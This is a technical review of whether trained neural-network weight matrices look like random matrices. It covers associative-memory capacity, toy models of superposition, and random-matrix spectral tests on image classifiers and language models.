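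Giorlandino and colleagues predict that, below capacity, the weights that store the most associations give each target score close to the same value, just above the largest competing score. They trained matrices with d = 150 at loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. Training did not lower the non-target scores, which followed a standard Gaussian distribution at every load. The target scores moved into the upper tail of that distribution, and their spread grew markedly once the load passed capacity.

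Barnfield and colleagues build a matrix that reaches capacity by correcting a Hebbian one. They use some of the coordinates for an ordinary Hebbian matrix and reserve the rest for corrections. The reserved block contains extra outer products only for inputs that the Hebbian part maps to the wrong output, or to the right output by too small a margin. As d grows, the reserved share of the coordinates shrinks to zero, so the corrections don't reduce capacity in the limit, but it shrinks extremely slowly. For 46,500 associations at d = 1000, their formula reserves 743 of the 1,000 coordinates, which makes the construction useful for the proof but impractical for storing facts.

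Close to capacity, the best matrix is the Hebbian matrix H with a small correction. By the calculation above, a matrix that works at a load of 0.45 must have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.95 with H. Giorlandino and colleagues describe the best weights as storing associations in a fundamentally different way from the Hebbian rule, which is a fair description of the scores, even though the matrices are similar.

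### The spectrum of a full matrix

This similarity suggests that the weights' singular values should approximately follow the quarter-circle law. At capacity there are far more associations than dimensions, so H looks almost Gaussian, and a small correction barely changes its singular values. Giorlandino and colleagues derive the same law by a separate calculation, which also covers matrices of limited rank.

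A matrix of rank κd can be written as QRᵀ, where Q and R each have d rows and κd columns. An attention head has this form, because its value and output matrices together act as one matrix of low rank. Under the rank limit, the highest average target score comes from keeping the κd largest singular values of H, with their vectors, and setting the rest to zero. The predicted spectrum at capacity is correspondingly the top κ fraction of the quarter-circle law, plus zeros. The capacity is half the share of the total squared singular values that this top fraction contains:

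α(κ) = ½ ∫ s² · √(4 − s²)/π ds

The integral runs from the cutoff c, above which a fraction κ of the quarter-circle law lies, up to 2.

| Rank | Cutoff c, if the largest singular value is 2 | Capacity | Associations at d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0.50 | 46,500 |
| d/2 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 42,000 |
| d/4 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 30,200 |

(The paper gives 0.46 for rank d/2, but its formula comes to 0.447.)

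The full-rank matrix has no spikes, so pruning at the edge of the band would delete the whole matrix and the 46,500 associations it stores. Removing only the smaller half of the singular values would still lose some of them because, by the formula, a matrix of rank 500 can store only about 42,000.

The singular values also can't show how well a matrix stores its associations. In the limit, the Hebbian matrix and the best matrix have the same spectrum, although their capacities differ fourfold. A Gaussian matrix drawn independently of the pairs has this spectrum too, and it gets only one of 46,500 inputs right on average.

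Matrices of limited rank are easier to distinguish from ordinary noise because their non-zero singular values start abruptly at the cutoff, where a Marchenko–Pastur band would taper off smoothly. But the spectrum looks like that of a random matrix with its small singular values removed, so we can infer the limited rank from it but nothing about the associations.

### What the simulations found

Giorlandino and colleagues tested the prediction by training matrices with κ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on inputs and outputs with random Gaussian directions. They used the Adam optimiser to minimise cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing one answer from a list, and stopped after 512 steps or when accuracy reached 99.9%. Near capacity, the histograms of the non-zero singular values closely followed the predicted curves at all three ranks, even though the capacities were still well above their limits.

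For comparison, they plotted the spectrum of the initial weights, which are the product of two random matrices. Such a product has far more small singular values than a single random matrix. At κ = 1, if we rescale both so that the largest singular value is 2, the root-mean-square singular value is 0.77 for the product and 1 for the single matrix. Training a full-rank product would therefore move its spectrum towards that of a single random matrix. The distance from the quarter-circle law would shrink as the network learned, so it would be a misleading measure of learning.

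It isn't clear that this move happened at κ = 1. According to the caption of the accuracy figure, all the runs trained QRᵀ, but according to the appendix, the full-rank runs trained W directly, starting from independent Gaussian entries. If the appendix is right, the weights in those runs already had a quarter-circle spectrum at the start, and training left its shape unchanged. The runs at κ = 0.25 and 0.5 could only have started from a product, so this doubt doesn't apply to them.

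The final spectrum of the full-rank weights is unlikely to be left over from initialisation, even if they started with a quarter-circle spectrum. The initial entries had a standard deviation of 1/d, or 0.0067 for d = 150, and a single full-sized Adam step changes an entry by about 0.01. After a few dozen steps, the learned part should be much larger than the initial noise. The truncated spectra at lower ranks also match the prediction and don't resemble the spectra at initialisation.

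The simulations tested only the distribution of the singular values. The directions have no preferred axis, so under plain gradient descent from Gaussian weights, rotation invariance would make the singular vectors uniformly random. Adam breaks this symmetry because it rescales the update for each weight separately, so the singular vectors of its solutions might not pass the Porter–Thomas test.

### What is proved and what is predicted

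The evidence for the capacities is stronger than the evidence for the spectrum. Barnfield and colleagues prove that no matrix works above a load of 1/2. A successful W must have a positive inner product with every matrix of the form (vᵢ − vⱼ)uᵢᵀ, but they show that above this load, some positive combination of these matrices almost certainly sums to zero, so no such W exists. They also prove that the Hebbian matrix works below a load of 1/8, and state without proof that it fails above it. A heuristic calculation by Giorlandino and colleagues gives the same limit.

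The capacities for limited rank are only partly proved. Giorlandino and colleagues work mainly with a simplified problem in which each input has its own independent set of competing outputs. For that problem, they prove the capacity formula at every rank. For the original problem with a rank limit, they prove that the predicted number of associations can be stored, but not that storing more is impossible. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, produced the first version of this proof, and the authors then checked and revised the proof with the model.

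The predicted spectrum comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. The method calculates the typical volume of the set of working matrices by considering several copies of the problem and then extrapolating to zero copies. This extrapolation has no general justification, although later proofs have confirmed many results obtained this way. The calculation also assumes that all the copies are related in the same way, which is safe at full rank, where the set of working matrices is convex, but less safe at lower ranks. The prediction applies to the simplified problem, and only the simulations support extending it to the original one.

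The proofs establish part of the spectral claim. In the repaired Hebbian matrix, only a vanishing share of the singular values belongs to the correction block, and the rest follow the quarter-circle law in the limit. This proves that a matrix can store the maximum number of associations and have a noise-like spectrum. According to the replica calculation, such matrices are typical.

### Which networks the result covers

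The quarter-circle prediction applies close to capacity. At lower loads, many quite different matrices store all the associations, and a network's initialisation and training determine which one it learns. Nobody knows how close the layers of a real language model are to capacity in this sense.

Real layers may also have an easier task, because the target doesn't have to rank first if later layers can refine the answer. Barnfield and colleagues derive a capacity for this looser kind of retrieval. At d = 1000, it is about 123,000 associations if nearly every target only has to rank in the top 1%. The quarter-circle prediction doesn't cover this case.

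It also does not cover layers with nonlinearities. Nichani and colleagues prove that a two-layer nonlinear network can also store a number of associations nearly proportional to its number of weights. In their proof sketch, the first layer has random Gaussian weights and the second holds all the associations. The first layer would therefore pass every test for noise, even though the second layer would be useless without it.

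The facts in the model are also unstructured, because each input is randomly paired with a different output. Real facts have patterns, such as many cities sharing a country. Nichani and colleagues note that when inputs share outputs, the capacity of a linear layer may fall as low as d. Shared outputs can also produce spikes, as in the earlier example with ten classes.

The embeddings in the model are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, but a change of variables extends the result to correlated Gaussian embeddings. If the inputs have covariance Σᵤ and the outputs Σᵥ, Giorlandino and colleagues define

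W̃ = Σᵥ^(1/2) W Σᵤ^(1/2)

W gives the same scores with the correlated embeddings as W̃ gives with isotropic ones, so the capacity stays the same. But the quarter-circle law applies to W̃, while the actual weights, W = Σᵥ^(−1/2) W̃ Σᵤ^(−1/2), are largest in the directions where the embeddings vary least.

Moderate correlations change the spectrum only slightly. If the inputs have four times as much variance in half of the dimensions as in the other half, the largest singular value of W is 2.2 times the root-mean-square value instead of 2. A researcher who fits the edge of the band to the data could easily miss this. A single unusual direction has a much larger effect. If the standard deviation of the inputs along one direction is a tenth of what it is elsewhere, the best W has a spike at about 10, while the band ends at 2. The Hebbian matrix has no spike for that direction, but it has a large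 one for a direction in which the inputs vary ten times as much as elsewhere. With correlated embeddings, a spike could therefore mark either a direction in which the inputs vary a lot or one in which they barely vary, depending on how close training has come to the best weights.

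## Controlled experiments: the spectra of trained toy models of superposition

The matrices in the last two sections used random feature directions, but a network that learns its own directions may find better ones. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is convenient for checking this because the experimenter chooses the features and can see the whole dictionary matrix. When the features are independent and equally important, the trained dictionaries are usually more regular than random ones, and their spectra look quite different from noise.

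### What the toy model learns

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into d numbers, Wx, and reconstructs the input with the same matrix:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

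Superposition lowers the loss only because of the ReLU. For a linear version of the model, Elhage and colleagues give a loss that adds (1 − |wᵢ|²)² for each feature and (wᵢ·wⱼ)² for each pair. If the features are equally important, this equals the sum of (1 − λ)² over the d eigenvalues λ of WWᵀ, plus n − d. This is lowest when every eigenvalue is 1, and representing more than d features cannot lower it further. In the ReLU model, when only feature i is active, with strength 1, output j should be zero, but the ReLU receives wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ. If wⱼ·wᵢ is negative, the ReLU removes the error, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive errors. Two features in opposite directions, called an antipodal pair, can therefore share one dimension and interfere only when both are active, which is rare if the features are sparse.

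In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense inputs, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and ignored the rest. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions in antipodal pairs while the most important ones kept their own. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition. With two features and one dimension, the switch between ignoring the second feature and pairing it with the first was abrupt.

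When all features have the same importance, the arrangements become very regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to unit length. A feature with its own dimension has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature in an antipodal pair has 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each of which matched a geometric shape. The network built its 30-dimensional arrangement out of these small shapes, placed in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so most pairs of features did not interfere at all.

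| Arrangement | Features / dimensions | Dᵢ | Eigenvalues of WWᵀ | Singular values of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 / 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Triangle | 3 / 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 / 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Pentagon | 5 / 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Square antiprism | 8 / 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 | 1.63 |

(The last two columns assume unit-length features and exactly regular shapes. The tetrahedron and triangle are simplices, shapes in which every feature overlaps equally with every other.)

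Each shape is a tight frame in its own subspace, so it contributes one eigenvalue, repeated for each dimension it occupies. A network made of triangles and antipodal pairs has only two distinct eigenvalues, however large it is. Over a wide range of sparsity, the 400-feature network used antipodal pairs, so it represented about 60 features in 30 dimensions and had 30 eigenvalues at 2. Sixty random directions in the same 30 dimensions would give eigenvalues spread from about 0.17 to 5.83.

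Such a network also fails the spacing test, because many of its singular values coincide, whereas those of a random matrix would repel each other. It may still pass the Porter–Thomas test on its left singular vectors. The loss depends only on WᵀW, which stays the same if we rotate the hidden space, so plain gradient descent from random Gaussian weights gives the final arrangement a random orientation. The entries of the left singular vectors then look Gaussian even though the features form perfect triangles.

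In the experiment with 20 features, pruning the smallest singular values of a moderately sparse network would delete its most important features first. Those features have eigenvalues near 1, while the less important ones stored in pairs have eigenvalues near 2.

### How overlaps determine the spread of the spectrum

A short calculation links the flatness of a spectrum to the overlaps between features. Suppose W has n unit-length columns in d dimensions, and let q be the mean squared overlap between different columns. As in the random dictionary, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared overlaps, which is n + n(n − 1)q. Dividing the mean of the squared eigenvalues by the square of their mean gives

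R = (d/n) · (1 + (n − 1)q)

For random directions, q is 1/d, so R is almost exactly 1 + d/n. R can never be less than 1, because the mean of a set of squares is at least the square of the mean. It equals 1 only when all the eigenvalues are equal, so that WWᵀ = (n/d)I and W is a tight frame. Setting R to 1 and solving for q gives

q = (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

which is the square of the Welch bound. A tight frame therefore has the lowest mean squared overlap possible.

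For the earlier dictionary of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, R is 1.125 if the directions are random and 1 if they form a tight frame. The mean squared overlap is only an eighth lower in the tight frame. With more features per dimension, the two become harder to distinguish. At 100 features per dimension, the mean squared overlaps differ by 1%, and the eigenvalues of the random dictionary have a standard deviation of 10% of their mean.

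A flat spectrum does not determine how the overlaps are distributed. Six features in three dimensions could form three antipodal pairs, with an overlap of −1 within each pair and zero otherwise. They could also lie along the six diagonals of an icosahedron, where every overlap is 0.45 in absolute value. Both arrangements are tight frames with three eigenvalues of 2, but the largest absolute overlap is as big as possible in the first and as small as possible in the second.

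### When training must produce tight frames

Ivanov and colleagues prove that networks that use their dimensions fully must have this kind of geometry. They start from the fact that the values Dᵢ add up to at most the rank of W, and they call the capacity saturated when the sum reaches this limit. The antipodal pairs above are an example, since 60 features with half a dimension each use all 30 dimensions.

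The proof compares Dᵢ with the leverage ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F is WWᵀ and F⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The leverages always add up to the rank of W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ, with equality only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. If the Dᵢ also add up to the rank, each must equal its leverage, so every feature direction must be an eigenvector of F. Ivanov and colleagues call this spectral localisation. Features with different eigenvalues are then orthogonal, and those that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame in the subspace they span.

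The theorem allows many different eigenvalues, so it does not imply a flat spectrum for the whole matrix. One could place antipodal pairs along 512 orthogonal axes and choose their lengths so that the singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur curve exactly. The toy models don't do this when all features are equally important, because the represented features then have similar lengths.

The proof also assumes saturation. To support this assumption, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. They found that the Dᵢ added up to approximately d throughout, with a slightly larger shortfall at high sparsity. They also argue that, under uniform sparsity, tight frames are fixed points of gradient descent, so a network that reaches one can stay there, though this does not show that training reaches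 one.

The 3,200 runs are more informative for wider networks. If all 1,024 features had random directions of unit length, the Dᵢ would add up to about nd/(n + d − 1). With 16 dimensions, that is already 98.6% of the limit, so a sum close to 16 is hardly evidence of a regular arrangement. With 512 dimensions, it is only 67%, so a sum close to the limit is strong evidence against random directions. Sparsity matters too, since a network trained on dense inputs can reach the limit without any superposition, by representing d features in orthogonal directions.

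Near-saturation is also a weaker condition than it sounds. A feature's relative shortfall, 1 − Dᵢ/ℓᵢ, is roughly the squared relative spread of the eigenvalues it overlaps with. A 1% shortfall therefore permits a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean, which is what a random dictionary has at 100 features per dimension. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total is within 1% of the limit, features with a shortfall of 10% or more can hold at most 10% of the leverage. But a random dictionary with many features per dimension could satisfy this without any such features. The tight-frame result is thus most informative when there are a few features per dimension, but interpretability researchers usually expect many more in language models.

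### Overlaps in larger toy models and in language models

Liu and colleagues trained similar models on features of unequal frequency. The probability that feature i is active was proportional to 1/i^α, with α between 0 (all equally frequent) and 2 (very unequal). Most of their models had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, with about one feature active at a time. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the feature directions, left few features represented. Negative weight decay, which pulls each direction towards length 1, kept all of them represented.

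With strong superposition, the lengths fell into two groups, one just above 1 and one just below. More frequent features were more likely to be in the longer group, which contained roughly d²/2 features, or all of them if there were fewer than that. This is close to the maximum size, d(d + 1)/2, of an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame in which all overlaps have the same absolute value. Liu and colleagues argue that training favours such arrangements because a bias can cancel interference more easily if the largest overlap is small.

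The overlaps within the longer group support this when the features are about equally frequent. Squared overlaps between random directions have a mean of 1/d and a variance of about 2/d². The trained features had the same mean, to within the resolution of the plots, but a much smaller variance, sometimes near zero, so they were closer to regular packing than to random directions. When the frequencies were very unequal, the variance exceeded the random value. The paper interprets this as a different kind of structure, in which frequent features get more room.

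The spectrum, though, depends on the mean squared overlap, not the variance. A tight frame of d²/2 directions would have a mean squared overlap 18% below the random value of 1/d at d = 10, but only 2% below it at d = 100. Across all features, both longer and shorter, some models had a mean squared overlap above 1/d. By the formula for R, their spectra would be more uneven than a random dictionary's if all their features had unit length. A network can therefore pack its most important features very regularly and still have an irregular dictionary overall.

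The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured between token directions in language models can't show whether the packing is random or regular. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the mean squared overlap would be 0.00130 for random directions and 0.00128 for a tight frame, a difference of 1.5%. Liu and colleagues describe the data as noisy and did not fit a line to them.

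The averages could also hide a spike from a direction that all the tokens share. In the GPT-2 example, a mean signed overlap of 0.01 could raise the mean squared overlap by as little as 8%, but it would give WWᵀ an eigenvalue of at least 500, while the band for random directions ends at about 83. Liu and colleagues expect the overlaps to be slightly positive on average, because several words can often continue the same sentence.

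### Features that occur together

Real features are often correlated, and Elhage and colleagues found that correlation changes how the feature directions are arranged. Features that were always active together tended to get orthogonal directions. If there weren't enough dimensions for that, their directions were placed side by side, and in denser data they merged into one. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions.

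One of these experiments used two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, with all the features in a group active together. The directions within each group were nearly orthogonal. If they were exactly orthogonal and of unit length, each group would contribute the identity matrix to WWᵀ, and all ten eigenvalues would be 2 however the groups were rotated relative to each other. The correlations determine which features are orthogonal to which, but this structure does not appear in the spectrum.

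In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used more realistic correlations. Their features were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input was a list of zeros and ones recording which words appeared in a passage. When they compressed these lists into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in calendar order.

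These arrangements work because overlap can help when words tend to occur together. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, seeing one is evidence for the other. Prieto and colleagues' network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word.

Clustering doesn't always produce spikes. Prieto and colleagues explain that the best linear network projects the data onto the d directions in which the data vary most. The correlations determine which directions the network keeps, but it keeps them all at the same strength, so WᵀW is a projection matrix whose non-zero eigenvalues are all 1. For example, if the twelve months form a regular circle in two dimensions, neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but the two eigenvalues of WWᵀ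 are equal.

Weight decay favours the clustered solution because it penalises the sum of the directions' squared lengths. In the linear solution, this sum is d, so 10,000 words in 200 dimensions have an average squared length of 0.02. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires lengths near 1, so the sum is near 10,000.

If related features have similar directions and keep a length of 1, a group of k features with a mutual overlap of ρ affects the spectrum like one feature of squared length 1 + (k − 1)ρ, plus k − 1 slightly shortened ones. Among otherwise random directions, the group produces a spike when (k − 1)ρ is greater than √(n/d). For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, a group of 50 sports words would need an overlap of about 0.14 to produce a spike. At an overlap of 0.3, it would produce an eigenvalue near 69, just above the edge of the random band at 65. Smaller groups could easily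 produce no spike.

Weight decay can also make the clustered solution uneven. In a linear network with a penalty of c times the total squared weight, a direction in which the data have variance v gets an eigenvalue of 1 − c/(2v), or zero if that is negative. High-variance directions have eigenvalues just below 1, and the eigenvalues fall towards zero as the variance decreases. The spectrum would have no spikes above its main group, but it would look nothing like a Marchenko–Pastur band.

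The ReLU networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on text probably lie between these cases. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the standard they chose, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. They judged the geometry from reconstruction scores and two-dimensional projections of the directions, which do not determine the singular values. Their results are good evidence against random directions, but not evidence that the spectrum would look non-random.

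### Memorised examples

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter, Hume and colleagues trained the toy model on small, fixed sets of examples. With few examples, the model memorised them instead of learning general features. In two dimensions, the activation vectors of the training examples formed regular polygons, while the feature directions looked disorderly.

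The spectrum can be flat in this case too, for a different reason. Let xₜ be the training examples and hₜ their activation vectors. If the examples have unit length and are nearly orthogonal, as sparse examples usually are, then the smallest matrix that maps each example to its activation vector is approximately

W = Σ hₜxₜᵀ

This is a Hebbian matrix with examples in place of features. WWᵀ is approximately the sum of hₜhₜᵀ, so a regular polygon of examples gives two equal eigenvalues, as a regular polygon of features would. Each feature's column of W is a mixture of the activation vectors of all the examples in which that feature occurs, so the columns don't have to form a regular polygon. A flat spectrum therefore shows that either the features or the training examples are evenly arranged, but not which.

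### From dictionaries to connection matrices

The toy models tell us much less about connection matrices, even if the features on both sides are as regular as possible.

A connection matrix with one equal-strength association for each of p inputs can be written as W = VUᵀ, where U contains the input directions and V the output directions. If U and V are tight frames and each feature is associated with itself, so that V = U, then W is p/d times the identity and its spectrum is flat. If U and V are instead independent random tight frames, the singular values of W fill a continuous band from 0 to 2√(p/d − 1). With ten associations per dimension (p/d = 10), the band ends at 6.0, about 5% below the edge for a Gaussian matrix with the same total squared weight. With random directions in place of tight frames, it would end about 4.5% above that edge. As the number of associations per dimension grows,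 the spectra for independent tight frames and for random directions both converge to the quarter-circle law.

Two dictionaries with perfectly flat spectra can therefore produce a connection matrix with a nearly random spectrum, because the irregularity comes from which inputs are paired with which outputs. For factual recall, the network has to learn this pairing. The regular geometry of the toy models is a good reason to doubt that trained dictionaries look random when they have only a few features per dimension, but it is little evidence against the spectral claim for connection matrices.

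Training also affects the two kinds of matrix differently. In the toy model, the same matrix encodes and decodes the features, so reducing their overlaps directly reduces the error. Training a connection matrix between fixed embeddings can't change the overlaps between them, only how the matrix combines their directions. In simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues, this training produced a quarter-circle spectrum rather than a flat one.

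Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. Real connection matrices also differ from one another. Staats and colleagues found that a transformer's value matrices developed clear outliers late in training, while its attention-output matrices stayed closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law.

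## Observation: random-matrix tests on trained networks

Researchers can measure the spectrum of a network trained on photographs or text, but they don't know its features in advance, so they have to infer from the spectrum where the learned content lies. Measurements fairly consistently show that many weight matrices keep a large bulk that still looks random after training, but it is much less clear what that bulk consists of.

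### Image classifiers

The usual interpretation of the bulk dates to a 2022 paper by Thamm and colleagues. Their main network, MLP512, has three hidden layers of 512 neurons and sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They also trained a wider network and a small convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and downloaded three larger classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19) already trained on the much bigger ImageNet dataset.

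In MLP512's second layer, most singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, with nearly the same parameters as before. A few larger values lay beyond the curve's upper edge. Martin and Mahoney had described such values in large networks as a power-law tail, but Thamm and colleagues rejected a power law in six of the eight layers they checked.

The spacings between singular values fitted the Wigner surmise in all 22 layers tested, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.99. These p-values are a little too high, since a well-calibrated test would give 22 values of at least 0.16 only about 2% of the time. This is probably because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent observations. In a random matrix, a wide spacing tends to follow a narrow one, so the spacings vary less as a group than independent ones would. This makes an already easy test even easier to pass.

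Thamm and colleagues also looked for order over longer distances by counting how many unfolded singular values fall in an interval of fixed length. In intervals that contain ten values on average, the count has a variance of about 0.9 for a random matrix and 10 for independently scattered points. The trained layers stayed close to the random-matrix prediction. This test is more demanding than the spacing test, but it also uses unfolded values, so it doesn't measure the overall shape of the spectrum either.

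The singular vectors gave the clearest sign of learning. Thamm and colleagues ranked them by singular value and averaged the Porter–Thomas p-values over about 15 neighbours at a time. In MLP512, the wider network, AlexNet and VGG19, the p-values were high for small and medium singular values and dropped only for the largest ones. The sum of the fourth powers of a vector's entries also rose for the largest singular values. This sum is about 3/512 for a random vector with 512 entries and 1 for a vector that uses a single neuron. In the small convolutional network, by contrast, vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated from random-matrix predictions, but Thamm and colleagues considered this result less reliable because the matrix had only 300 singular values.

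They concluded that "the majority of the weight matrix does not contain relevant information" and that learning may be concentrated in the largest singular values. They left open whether the method works beyond image classification. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2024) repeated the conclusion for image networks in *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*.

MLP512's accuracy suggests that it learned more than a simple rule. It classified all 50,000 training images correctly, but only 54.7% of new ones. A rule that works for 55% of new images would presumably work for about 55% of the training images too, so the network must have fitted the other 22,500 or so more or less individually. Their labels amount to about 75,000 bits, or 0.04 bits for each of the network's 2.1 million weights. So little information per weight could easily go undetected in the bulk, although it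 could also be in the outliers.

### Transformers

Tests on language models changed the conclusion about the largest singular values. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Staats and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model from Google, along with Pythia-410M and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They found outliers at both ends of the spectrum and large differences between matrix types. The table gives their results for the tenth transformer block of Pythia and Llama. Query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, value and attention-output matrices carry the content passed between tokens, and the remaining types belong to the feedforward layers.

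| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Outliers at the top | Outliers at the top |
| Key, value | Outliers at the top | Outliers at both ends |
| Attention-output | Stays within the band | Stays within the band |
| Gate-projection | Not present | Outliers at both ends |
| Up-projection | Outliers at both ends | Outliers at both ends |
| Down-projection | Outliers at both ends | No outliers at the bottom |

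Whether a matrix has outliers below the Marchenko–Pastur band depends partly on its shape. For a square matrix, the band starts at zero, so no singular value can lie below it. For a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix with entries of variance 1, the band runs from 32 to 96, and training can push a singular value above or below it. Pythia's key and value matrices are square, while Llama's are rectangular, which may explain the whole difference between them in the table.

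The way Staats and colleagues fitted the curve could also create some false outliers at the bottom. They calculated the variance from all the entries of a matrix, including the contribution of its large outliers. Suppose those outliers hold 20% of the total squared weight of a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, and the rest is pure noise. The fitted band would be 12% too wide and start at 35.8 instead of 32, leaving about 30 ordinary noise values below it. This can't fully explain the small outliers, because their singular vectors also aligned with the main directions of the model's activations, which a fitting error would not cause.

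Outliers also became more common with depth and training time. The late outliers in value matrices appeared in block 20 of Pythia towards the end of its 143,000 training steps, while matrices in block 2 had fewer and smaller ones. Staats and colleagues suggest that early layers receive weaker gradients.

The attention-output matrices, the most interesting case for superposition, stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur law in all three models. Staats and colleagues infer that these matrices learned relatively little. In the abstract of the final version, they explicitly treat agreement with random-matrix theory as evidence of randomness. But an attention-output matrix that stored thousands of associations of similar strength could have the same spectrum.

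Testing the output matrix separately is also a problem, because an attention head's value and output matrices act only as a product. As with word embeddings, transforming one and undoing the transformation in the other can change both spectra without changing the model's behavior. If the output matrix looks random while the value matrix has outliers, that may therefore partly reflect how training divided the product between them.

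With longer training, some spectra stop looking random. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, examined individual attention heads in OLMo 2, an open family of language models. After 20 billion tokens of training, the spectra of the heads in a one-billion-parameter model had begun to develop a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens on, they had outliers and several narrow peaks, which fitted neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law. Larger models trained on trillions of tokens showed the same pattern. A matrix made of a few groups of evenly spread, equally strong directions would have such peaks, as the toy models do, but they could have other causes.

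Borodin and colleagues then trained the models further on specialised text, such as mathematics. The singular values hardly changed, and most of the adaptation was in the singular vectors. When they put the old singular values back into the adapted models, the models' quality did not change. A test based only on singular values would therefore find almost no difference after this training, even though the model had become much better at mathematics.

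### Methods that assume the bulk is noise

Some recent methods assume from the start that the part of the spectrum that looks random is noise, which is doubtful. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) models each trained matrix as a signal plus a matrix of independent random entries. Singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur band "are regarded as noise", and a formula estimates how well the remaining singular vectors match those of the signal.

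Nishikawa and colleagues checked the formula by adding a rank-2 signal to random matrices, and its predictions were accurate to about 0.001. This confirms the mathematics, but it can't show that trained weights consist of a low-rank signal and noise, because the test matrices were built that way. For the trained networks, the researchers chose types for which earlier work had ruled out heavy-tailed spectra, so the networks were not a random sample.

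Their counts of outliers suggest that the assumption fits some layers better than others. In AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, only 10 or 11 singular values lay above the edge, out of 1,024 and 4,096. Both datasets have ten classes, so this is close to the ten spikes that a simple Hebbian matrix with ten outputs would have. In a smaller fully connected network, the second layer had 20 outliers out of 512 after training on handwritten digits, and 95 after training on the harder CIFAR-10 images. A signal that spans 95 of 512 directions is only loosely "low-rank". If the learned components vary continuously in strength and 95 of them are strong enough to clear the edge, there are probably others just below it.

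*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* makes similar assumptions but states them more carefully. It assumes that each trained matrix is the sum of an independent random part and a structured part that is "low rank or approximately low rank relative to the width". It calls these assumptions "modeling devices" and says they do not describe vision transformers as a whole. It also "does not claim that every sub-edge direction is noise".

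The assumption still affects what the method removes. A layer that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law more closely is a better candidate for heavy pruning, although a later step can restore useful weights. In one vision transformer, the fitted bulk contained 99.73% of one layer's spectrum, with a fit error of 0.01, and 73% of another layer's, with a fit error of 0.74. The first layer may well contain more noise, but the storage theory predicts an equally good fit for a matrix filled to capacity with associations.

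*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* applies the same rule to the covariance of activations. It projects each layer onto its outlier directions and retrains the smaller model to match the original. Retraining makes the method more practical, but good accuracy afterwards doesn't show that the discarded directions carried no information, because the model could have relearned what was lost.

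### Leftover initialisation

The main alternative to superposition is that a random-looking bulk is left over from initialisation. A trained matrix can always be written as

W = W₀ + δW

where W₀ is the matrix before training and δW is everything that training added. If δW has low rank, as Thamm and colleagues believe it does in image classifiers, the result is a random bulk with a few outliers. Since they trained MLP512 without weight decay, nothing systematically shrank W₀, and the bulk kept nearly the same parameters throughout. For much of that bulk, leftover initialisation is probably the right explanation.

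The leftover-noise explanation is less convincing for models trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Suppose a run lasts 143,000 steps, as Pythia's did, with an average learning rate of 0.00015 and a weight decay of 0.1 applied separately from the gradient. The decay shrinks the initial weights W₀ to 12% of their original size. With a decay of 0.01, 81% remains. Whether the bulk of a language model's spectrum could be leftover noise therefore depends heavily on the weight decay used in training, which the final spectrum does not show.

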